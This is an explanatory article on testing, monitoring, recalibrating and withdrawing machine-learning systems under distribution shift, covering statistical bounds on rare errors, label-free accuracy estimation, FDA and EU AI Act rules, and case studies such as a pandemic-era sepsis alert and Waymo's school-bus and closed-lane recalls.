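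Teams can undermine a stress test by tuning their models on it. If developers add fog to the training or calibration images with the same software that the test uses, the test measures performance on that software's fog and gives little information about sleet. A Stanford project, summarised by CSET, the publisher of Rudner and Toner's series, suggests that such gains carry over very little. The researchers evaluated more than 500 models on animal photographs, medical images of cancer and satellite images, using five measures of reliability: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly changed data, detection of unfamiliar data, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. Adding edited copies of the training images, for example, affected accuracy on slightly changed data but did not clearly improve calibration. The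 main exception was starting from a pretrained model, which slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data but improved the other measures.

A good score on a stress test that the developers used for tuning is weak evidence about other shifts, and the test report should list every disturbance that they used in development.

Formal verification would be stronger than any stress test where it works, because it proves mathematically that no change within a defined range, such as altering each pixel slightly, can make a network violate a stated requirement. But the National Academies committee judges that current methods are "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, and notes that simple pixel changes often can't describe real shifts such as a change in the weather.

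### Keeping some shifts hidden from the developers

A separate group can test how a model performs under unanticipated shifts by choosing some shifts and keeping them secret from the developers. The developers hand over the finished system, and the testers report the result. *Shifts 2.0* does this with the Lausanne scans, which its organisers never released. Researchers submit their software to a server that runs it on the hidden data.

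Testing on shifts hidden from the developers exposes systems that do well only on disturbances the developers knew about. Repeated submissions weaken the test, because developers learn something about the hidden data from each score and will keep the changes that raise it. Testers can limit each team to a few attempts, return only a pass or a fail, and replace a hidden shift once a team has failed on it and tried to fix the problem.

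Developers do not anticipate a hidden shift, but testers have to think of it and find data for it, so the test covers only shifts that experts can imagine. The National Academies committee describes anticipating how new things may enter the operating domain as a key challenge for designers, and testers face the same difficulty. A hospital that assembled such a test in 2019 would probably have included new scanners and older patients, but not COVID-19.

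### Running silently alongside current practice

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. The team later compares the system's answers with what happened to the patients. The trial exposes problems that often don't show up in archived data, such as missing fields, results in the wrong units, images that arrive too late, and a mix of cases unlike the one in the test set. It also gives the hospital a realistic estimate of how many cases the system would defer each day.

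Finding the correct answers is harder. Suppose the system classifies 5,000 patients as healthy without showing doctors the results. The doctors send 500 of them for further tests because of their symptoms and find disease in 10. If the team counts the other 4,500 as healthy, the error rate is 0.2 percent, but nobody has checked those patients. If 300 of them, chosen at random, have a full examination and none is sick, the upper limit on the disease rate among the 4,500 is 1 percent, or 45 patients. The true error rate for all 5,000 could then be about 1.1 percent, more than five times the original figure.

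Other mistakes that can spoil a silent trial are harder to notice. Clinicians who see the output may change their decisions, and a team that repairs a fault partway through has to restart the count. A trial held only in summer doesn't test the uncertainty estimates under winter conditions.

Silent trials also leave out the effects of acting on the output. They don't show how clinicians respond when a model abstains, and Jabbour and colleagues found that abstention can change the kind of mistakes clinicians make. The FDA describes reader studies for examining such responses, which compare people's performance with and without the device. A car can also run new software silently while a person drives. If the software would have braked when the driver didn't, the recording can't show what the car behind would have done.

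### Rare errors need many cases

Tests run into a limit of sample size even when the data don't shift. Suppose the true error rate is p and the cases are independent. The probability that a system gets all n test cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that probability has dropped to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

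The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that a system makes at most one error in 10,000 cases, a team therefore needs about 30,000 cases without an error. It needs about 47,000 cases if one error occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

A system that barely meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. Even one with half the permitted error rate, one in 20,000, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. Teams need either a system much better than required or a much larger test.

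Only the cases the model answers count, so at 60 percent coverage the team needs 50,000 labelled cases to get 30,000 answers. To make the same claim about a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, the team would have to label about a million unselected cases or recruit patients from that group specifically.

The real requirement is higher for two reasons. The FDA warns that treating several observations from one patient as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. If 30,000 images come from 3,000 patients and errors on the same patient always occur together, the test has only 3,000 independent cases and supports a limit of one in 1,000. The labels also contain mistakes. If the experts mislabel one image in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 images.

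### Site-level failures need many sites

A model may work at nine hospitals and fail at the tenth because of its scanner. When the question is whether the system will work at a new hospital, each hospital in the test is one observation, however many patients it contributes. If the system fails at a share q of all hospitals, the probability that m randomly chosen hospitals show no failure is (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

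$$q=1-0.05^{1/m},\qquad m=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If a system passes at all ten randomly sampled hospitals, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, or 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires passes at 59 hospitals, since ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4.

| Randomly chosen sites, all without failure | Upper limit on the share of sites where the system fails |
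|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing more patients at each site does not lower these limits. A test with no errors in 3,000 cases at each of ten hospitals supports a claim of at most one error in 10,000 cases on average across those ten, but there could still be up to a 26 percent chance that the system fails at a hospital outside the group.

In its draft, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. By this calculation, a system could succeed at three sites and still fail at most others. The FDA doesn't claim that three sites give a statistical guarantee, and it also recommends subgroup analysis and a monitoring plan. Still, buyers should not take approval based on such evidence as proof that the system works everywhere.

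Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the test recognises every failing hospital and that the hospitals are sampled at random. If the test catches only 80 percent of failing hospitals because it has few cases at each, 59 successes support a limit of 6 percent instead of 5. Hospitals that volunteer for trials are often large, well equipped and interested in the technology, so they are not a random sample. A company that will sell to only 20 hospitals can avoid this sampling problem by testing at all of them.

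The problem is even worse for shifts over time. Nobody can draw a random sample of future epidemics, software updates or changes in the law, so this formula cannot give a limit for future shifts from any number of past ones.

### Unlabelled data cannot settle accuracy or calibration

Labels are expensive, but a team can often get plenty of unlabelled images from a new hospital. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the team cannot use these images to check the model without also making assumptions about the shift.

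Suppose a model predicts whether patients are sick based on whether their chest scans show a shadow. In the old data, half the patients were sick, and the shadow appeared in 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones. Of the patients with a shadow, 75 percent were therefore sick, so the model predicts "sick" with a confidence of 0.75. Without a shadow, it predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.875. On the old data, it is perfectly calibrated and right 80 percent of the time.

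At a new hospital, 36 percent of scans show a shadow instead of 60 percent. This could be covariate shift, where the mix of images has changed but a shadow still means a 75 percent chance of disease. It could also be label shift, where only 10 percent of patients are sick but the scans of sick and healthy patients look as they did before.

| New hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
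| Scans with a shadow | 36% | 36% |
| Patients who are sick | 35% | 10% |
| "Sick" answers that are right (confidence 0.75) | 75% | 25% |
| "Healthy" answers that are right (confidence 0.875) | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |

The images and the model's outputs are the same in both columns, so any method that uses only those and the old labelled data must return the same estimate for both. Its accuracy estimate will be off by at least 5.5 points in one of the two cases, and its ECE estimate by at least 0.125. More unlabelled scans would not help, but labelling a few of the new ones would, since about 15 of 20 patients with a shadow should be sick in one case and about 5 in the other.

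Garg and colleagues' theorem applies to every such ambiguity. Suppose two different relations between input and correct answer are both compatible with what the team knows. Then there is a classifier that, wherever the two relations differ, picks an answer that is more likely under the first relation than under the second. Its accuracy depends on which relation holds, so the team cannot determine it from what it knows. If only one relation is compatible, the team can calculate the accuracy of any classifier, but it also knows enough to build the best possible one. Estimating accuracy for an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the optimal classifier.

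The theorem is about accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to calibration, because calibration also compares the model's output with the correct answers. If the correct answers can vary while everything the team observes stays fixed, then the share of correct predictions at a given confidence can vary too.

### Estimating accuracy without labels anyway

Researchers have nevertheless built estimators that work well on many benchmarks. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC):

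1. On labelled data from the old setting, measure the model's error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of cases falls. If 15 percent of the answers are wrong, 15 percent of the cases should be below the threshold.
3. On unlabelled data from the new setting, count the share of cases below that threshold. If it is 30 percent, the estimated accuracy is 70 percent.

Tests of average thresholded confidence (ATC) covered artificially corrupted photographs, newly collected versions of existing datasets, unfamiliar subgroups and shifts from real applications. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The number of answers below ATC's confidence threshold has to match the number of errors, but the threshold doesn't need to identify which answers are wrong.

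Each estimator relies on its own assumption about the shift.

| Estimator | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on the new data | The model is still calibrated | Confidence is too high after the shift |
| ATC | The share of cases below the old threshold still matches the error rate | Accuracy falls but confidence does not |
| Importance weighting | The team knows whether it faces covariate or label shift, and the old data cover the new | The assumption is wrong, or there is little overlap |
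| Regression on the distance between datasets | Accuracy falls with distance as it did on earlier labelled shifts | The new shift is of another kind |

Mean confidence is useless for testing calibration, because it is a reliable estimate of accuracy only if the model is already calibrated. ATC would have missed the shift in the opening worked example because the distribution of confidence stayed the same. Garg and colleagues found that the regression approach failed on a real shift, and they acknowledge that their own method, ATC, must also fail on some shifts.

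These estimators are most useful as alarms. A sharp drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to collect labels before going further. A stable estimate should not count as evidence of safety, because the estimate would also stay stable if the model had become confidently wrong.

### Models that pass the same test can behave differently

Suppose two models for detecting pneumonia are each right on 95 percent of held-out scans. One relies on the appearance of the lungs, and the other on a marker that the hospital's emergency department puts on its scans. The two signals agree in these scans, so the test can't distinguish the models, but only the first would still work at a hospital that doesn't use the marker.

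D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The training data and the held-out score don't determine which of many equally good models training will produce. They trained models for photographs, medical images and text several times, changing little more than the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed more on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

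Confidence can be underspecified too, so two copies with the same ECE at the old hospital may differ at the new one.

A team has to stress-test the exact model it will deploy, because retraining the same design on the same data with a new seed produces a different model, and the earlier results don't automatically carry over. Training several copies and comparing them on the stress tests also helps. Where they disagree, the training data didn't determine the behaviour, and the team can add data for those conditions or exclude them from deployment. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are reliable, because they may all have learned to rely on the same spurious marker.

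### What a safety case may conclude

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Despite the limits above, a team can sometimes write an honest safety case for a system that will be used on new data. Garg and colleagues' theorem rules out estimates that rest on no assumptions about the shift, but a team can often justify an assumption from other evidence. In the chest scan example, medical records showing a disease rate near 10 percent would rule out the version of covariate shift in the table.

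Varied tests help because they make it harder for one hidden weakness to escape all of them. A model that relies on a hospital's marker may pass a fog test, but it will probably fail at a held-out hospital. A margin covers some of what remains. Suppose the tests support an upper limit r on selective risk in the tested conditions, and at most a share s of the answered cases will come from outside them. Even if the model gets every one of those cases wrong, its overall selective risk is at most

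$$(1-s)\,r+s$$

If r is 0.5 percent and s is 1 percent, the limit is about 1.5 percent. This calculation needs no assumption about how the model behaves on unfamiliar data, but it does need a defensible value for s. A detector or a strict operating domain can keep s small in ordinary times, but during an event like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, s could approach 100 percent for weeks, making the limit useless.

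A hospital supplier could reasonably make this claim: "We are 95 percent confident that, for version 4.2 on the three scanner models we tested, selective risk stays below 2 percent at 95 percent or more of hospitals like the 59 we sampled at random. The system refers cases from any other scanner model to a doctor." Each part refers to a test that somebody can check. The supplier would also need enough labelled cases at each hospital to detect a risk above 2 percent.

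Testing before deployment cannot show that a model will remain calibrated under shifts that nobody foresaw. If the safety of the whole system depends on that calibration, more testing won't complete the safety case, and the designers have to add a protection that doesn't use the model's confidence. Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem either, because its guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with old ones.

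### What current rules ask for

#### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026, so its recommendations are not binding. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

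Under the FDA draft, manufacturers should explain how they set thresholds and calibrated the output, and test robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the inputs. The draft lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate a risk score. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* highlights the recommendation to validate on data from sites that did not supply training data. The draft doesn't set a maximum calibration error, and its passages on foreseeable changes cover only anticipated shifts. For unanticipated shifts, the FDA concedes that testing before release may not completely control the risks, and it encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring.

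The FDA's approach to generative AI may move further in that direction. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one question is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Some exchange of this kind is hard to avoid because a conclusive test needs so many cases and sites. It is defensible only if the monitoring can detect failures before they harm many patients.

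#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical level and doesn't explicitly require calibrated confidence, so a provider could meet this disclosure requirement without reporting calibration.

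These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards, which are still being developed.

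Some products may never come under Article 15 directly. The Omnibus moves machinery, which includes many factory robots, to rules for its own sector. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into those rules. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices in December 2025.

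#### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation and road transport have their own documents. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025, it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

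## Monitoring, recalibrating and withdrawing a deployed system

Deployment provides the inputs that the system actually receives, which earlier tests lacked. These inputs are available immediately, but the correct answers come later or never. A missed fracture may be discovered within days, whereas the British mammogram study described above included cancers found up to 39 months after screening. A hospital that waited for such outcomes would use a new scanner for three years before judging it.

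*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides monitoring into two stages, one testing whether the patient population has changed and the other whether performance has fallen. The first is more common because, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains, correct answers are usually unavailable at the time of detection, so a detector can use only the inputs.

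### Five signals, in order of arrival

| Signal | Arrives | Reveals | Misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | At once | New scanners, missing fields, a different mix of patients | New diagnostic criteria, changes in features nobody measures | Harmless changes, many tests at once |
| Confidence distribution | At once | Shifts that make the model less sure | Confident errors | More cases that are hard but correctly handled |
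| Abstention rate | At once | Shifts that push cases below the threshold | Confident errors, changes that cancel out | Busy seasons, a changed threshold |
| Human overrides | Hours to days | Errors that people can see, new rules or treatments | Errors that people share or never review | New staff, differences of opinion |
| Labelled outcomes | Days to years | Any rise in errors, including from new criteria | Errors in cases without a recorded outcome | Small samples, wrong labels |

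Input monitors raise the most false alarms. One that tests 200 measurements a day at a 1 percent significance level will raise about two alarms a day when nothing has changed. Input monitors can also raise alarms over real but harmless changes, like the scanner logo in the earlier example. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising alarms over changes that don't reduce performance.

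The abstention rate is easy to track because it determines the reviewers' workload, but it can stay stable while the error rate rises. In the opening worked example, accuracy fell but confidence did not, so the number of cases below the threshold stayed the same.

The number of deferred cases can also stay the same when two changes offset each other. Suppose a hospital starts sending its most difficult patients elsewhere, which removes 50 deferrals a week. In the same week, a new scanner adds 50 doubtful images, which the model defers, and another 50 that it misreads with high confidence. The reviewers receive as many cases as before, but none of the 50 misread images. If a team always refers the least certain tenth of cases, the abstention rate stays at 10 percent however the data change. Plotting the rate for each scanner and ward exposes some of these problems, but to find confident errors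 a team must send reviewers a random sample of the cases the model answers.

The number of human overrides is an imperfect measure of a model's errors, because an override reflects a person's judgment, which may be wrong. The count includes correct predictions that a doctor rejected and leaves out wrong ones that a tired doctor accepted.

#### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

Labelled outcomes measure errors directly, but hospitals rarely record them for a representative set of patients. Suppose a system assesses 600 patients. It reports disease in 100, and biopsies confirm it in 80. It clears the other 500, of whom 15 are sick. Only 5 of those 15 return with symptoms, so the other 495 cleared patients have no recorded outcome.

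The records therefore contain 105 outcomes with 25 errors, an error rate of 24 percent. The true rate is 35 in 600, or 6 percent. Judged by the same records, the system found 80 of 85 sick patients, or 94 percent, but it actually found 80 of 95, or 84 percent. Incomplete records can thus make a system look worse on one measure and better on another.

The hospital can correct both figures by examining a random tenth of the 495 patients and counting each result ten times. This gives the right answer on average, but about a third of these samples would include none of the ten undetected patients. Treatment can also distort the records, because a warning looks like a false alarm if a doctor acts on it and prevents the illness.

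### Testing continuously for harmful shift

Even with good labels, frequent checking causes false alarms. A team that runs an ordinary test at the 5 percent level on fresh data every week has a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that a team can check after every case. They count a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's average loss by more than a chosen tolerance ε. The loss can be the error rate or the Brier score, so the test can track calibration as well as accuracy. It works as follows:

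1. From labelled old data, calculate an upper limit U on the old error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower limit L_t on the new error rate, using a formula that is valid at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U+\varepsilon$$

If the probability that U is too low is at most δ_S, and the probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ_T, then the probability of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long monitoring lasts.

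One way to obtain the lower limit is to treat the test as a bet. In the worked example, the model made 42 errors in 600 answers before the shift, which gives an upper limit of 9.3 percent at 97.5 percent confidence. Adding a tolerance of 2 percentage points puts the alarm level at 11.3 percent. The team then bets that the error rate is 20 percent. It starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 0.20/0.113 = 1.77 after each error and by 0.80/0.887 = 0.90 after each correct answer, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 40. If the true error rate is 11.3 percent or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40.

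If the error rate has risen to 20 percent, the alarm sounds after about 125 labelled answers on average. A rise to 14 percent is much harder to detect, because the bet on 20 percent would usually lose and even a bet on exactly 14 percent would need about 1,100 labels. A system that answers 20 cases a day could then run for almost two months before the alarm, even if every outcome were known the same day.

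When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record delays the alarm. If the error rate is 7 percent over the first 2,000 labelled answers and then jumps to 20 percent, the true average takes almost 1,000 more answers to pass 11.3 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them does. This reacts faster, but false alarms will eventually occur, and the team can control only how far apart they are.

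#### Using fewer labels, or none

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed. A second model guesses the correct answers for the unlabelled cases, and a small labelled sample corrects the bias in those guesses. For example, if the guesses imply an error rate of 12 percent on 10,000 unlabelled cases, and 11 percent on 200 labelled cases where the true rate is 18 percent, the corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 11) = 19 percent.

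The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is poor, though poor guesses bring little benefit. For example, if the deployed model is also used to guess the correct answers, the guesses always match its predictions, so the implied error rate is zero everywhere and the unlabelled cases add nothing.

Other tests use no new labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with a second model's estimates of them, and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. The method detected several kinds of shift in real datasets while controlling false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues point out that tests without labels rely on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. An unanticipated shift can break these assumptions, so these tests, like the label-free accuracy estimates described earlier, are useful as alarms but not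 as evidence of safety.

### Adjusting prediction sets as answers arrive

Split conformal prediction keeps the same cutoff after deployment. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, that changes the cutoff after every case. If α is the target share of misses and α_t is the error allowance for case t, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

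where err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. After a miss the allowance falls, so the next set is larger. After a success it rises slightly. The run below has a target of 10 percent and a γ of 0.05, so a miss lowers the allowance by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005.

| Case | Allowance | Result | Next allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
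| 1 | 0.100 | Covered | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | Missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | Missed | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | Missed | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Covered | −0.025 |

When the allowance is zero or less, the set contains every possible answer. This happens in seven cases, the fifth through the eleventh.

Adding up the updates limits the total number of misses M after T cases. The allowance can't fall below −0.045, because a set that contains every answer cannot miss. Therefore

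$$M\le \alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1+0.045}{\gamma}=0.1\,T+2.9$$

There can be at most 102 misses in 1,000 cases. This bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one with unanticipated shifts, and does not require exchangeability.

The method controls only the total number of misses. A system could meet the target by listing every answer for easy patients and missing the diagnosis for the few who are seriously ill. The method also doesn't protect the first bad cases. Cases 2 to 4 were all misses, and larger sets later do not help a patient harmed by the first of them. Smaller steps reduce swings in set size but make the method react more slowly, and with a γ of 0.005, the limit rises to 120 misses in 1,000 cases. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. This suits a forecast of tomorrow's river temperature, but if answers arrive 200 cases late, the correction is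 also 200 cases late.

### Recalibrating or retraining

Before collecting labels, a team should check whether something has broken. If a laboratory starts sending results in different units, for example, the team can convert them back. When several problems appear together, the team also needs to know which matters most. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates how much performance each possible repair would recover, without needing current labels.

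If the data have really changed, the number of labels required depends on the correction. Six images were enough to restore the limit on missed retinal vessels, but the output became very cautious. Prediction sets that had to work separately for 60 classes needed at least 74 cases of each, or 4,440 in total. Fitting a new temperature takes a number of labels between these two. In the opening example, the top group has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 after the shift. If the task is a yes-or-no question, recalibrating with 200 randomly chosen labels will usually give that group a confidence between 0.72 and 0.86, and using 2,000 labels will narrow the range to between 0.76 and 0.81. A few hundred labels can therefore remove most of a large error, but a threshold that depends on one or two percentage points needs thousands.

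The labels must include cases that the model answered. Labels for deferred cases are the easiest to obtain, because a person has already decided those cases, but deferred cases are the low-confidence ones, and a temperature fitted only to them may be wrong at the threshold.

Recalibration may also leave a system deferring every case, as in the opening example, and the system is then useless until somebody makes the model more accurate. A team should retrain when no threshold achieves an acceptable error rate at a useful coverage, when the relation between input and answer has changed in ways that new confidence scores can't correct, or when a new disease is missing from the model's list. The retrained model then has to pass the deployment tests again. If the shift will probably end before the labels arrive, switching the system off temporarily is better than recalibrating or retraining.

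### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

The University of Michigan hospital chose this option when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because COVID-19 also causes fever. The committee already in charge of clinical AI at the hospital made the decision.

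The useful signals were the number of alerts and the nurses' complaints, both available within days. Neither proved that accuracy had fallen, but acting early carried little risk for the hospital because nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis themselves.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls show how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked. The first began with a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Because the buses and the law had not changed, a monitor that checked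 for changes in the inputs would have found none.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same month after a media report of one incident. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

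Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo declined because it believed the update was sufficient. In January 2026, a car in Austin passed a bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer to the car's query.

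In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. These later incidents may have had other causes, as the one in January did, so their timing doesn't yet show that the fix failed. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

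Citations are an example of outcomes recorded for only some cases. The NTSB notes that the bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without such cameras would record fewer violations. School buses also run much less in summer, so eight months without a citation include fewer encounters than eight months of school. The relevant figure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. If the cars previously illegally passed one in every 500 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 1,500 recorded encounters without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate had fallen.

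#### Closed lanes and hand signals

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. It began installing a fix on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The recall filing describes the changes but gives no test results.

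*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) says Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, for which it had no remedy yet.

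Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was in a collision after it had followed an officer's directions and something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed an update for this on 6 November.

Waymo claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars repeatedly fail at closed lanes, because closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles driven. A monitor that tracks only the overall crash rate would miss such a failure, so a team needs to count failures separately for the situations it considers most dangerous.

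### Discovering a failure and flagging uncertainty

In each of these cases, people discovered a problem after the system had encountered it. Monitoring succeeded, but the discoveries aren't evidence that the system's uncertainty estimates worked. A system that flags its uncertainty can protect the first patient or pedestrian affected by a problem, whom a later discovery cannot help.

The sepsis program gave high risk scores to more of the patients with COVID-19 and did not flag those patients' scores as uncertain. The cars that drove past school buses had first stopped for them. The fault was in a later decision about blocking traffic, and there is no public information on whether the cars' confidence was low at that point.

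On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better uncertainty estimates would not have helped, because the car detected the danger but responded too weakly. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, so its cars no longer had to make that decision there.

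A team should store the confidence score, the detector's score and the fallback decision for every incident. Suppose it discovers 20 serious errors in a year. If confidence was below the threshold in 15 of them, the estimates mostly worked and the team should examine the fallback. If confidence was high in 15, the estimates failed and the team needs another trigger for the fallback. Either way, it should check the same scores on ordinary cases, since a system that always reports low confidence would have flagged all 20 errors.

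### What the FDA has asked

Regulators have not settled what monitoring should include. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use. According to the law firm Covington, the topics include performance measures, data sources, the balance between human review and automation, and what should trigger a closer look. The FDA asked in particular how to identify and manage drift, for example by detecting changes in a device's inputs and outputs. It said the request did not set expectations for manufacturers.

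The FDA returned to the subject in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, described above, but again only asked for comments. Until the FDA decides what should trigger a response, hospitals and manufacturers have to decide for themselves.

### Writing the withdrawal rule in advance

A team should decide before deployment when it will switch the system off. After deployment, the people who decide may have a service to run or a product to defend, and the evidence will be incomplete. Waymo and the Austin school district disagreed about whether an update was sufficient when nobody had agreed what would count as sufficient. The table gives two example shutdown rules with invented thresholds.

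| | Hospital scan reader | Driverless taxis on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alerts or deferrals double within a month, the sequential test raises an alarm, or the system clears a patient with a listed emergency | A car enters a closed lane |
| Authority | The senior doctor on duty can switch it off, and only the AI committee can switch it back on | The shift supervisor can close freeways to the fleet, and only the safety board can reopen them |
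| Fallback | Doctors read every scan, with extra staff on call | Cars leave at the next safe exit and use other roads |
| Conditions for return | The team knows the cause, and a random sample of 150 answered cases contains no errors | The company knows the cause, and cars with safety drivers pass 300 varied closures without entering one |

The triggers include an early signal because labels may take too long to arrive. At the hospitals in the sepsis study, the share of patients flagged each day more than doubled in six weeks, so a trigger based on such a signal would probably have fired. Some alarms will be false, and a team can tolerate more false alarms if switching to its fallback causes little disruption.

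One person should be able to withdraw the system, because waiting for a meeting prolongs the danger. Restoring it is less urgent and should require more people and more evidence. A withdrawal can also cover only part of the operating domain, as when Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways but kept them running on other streets.

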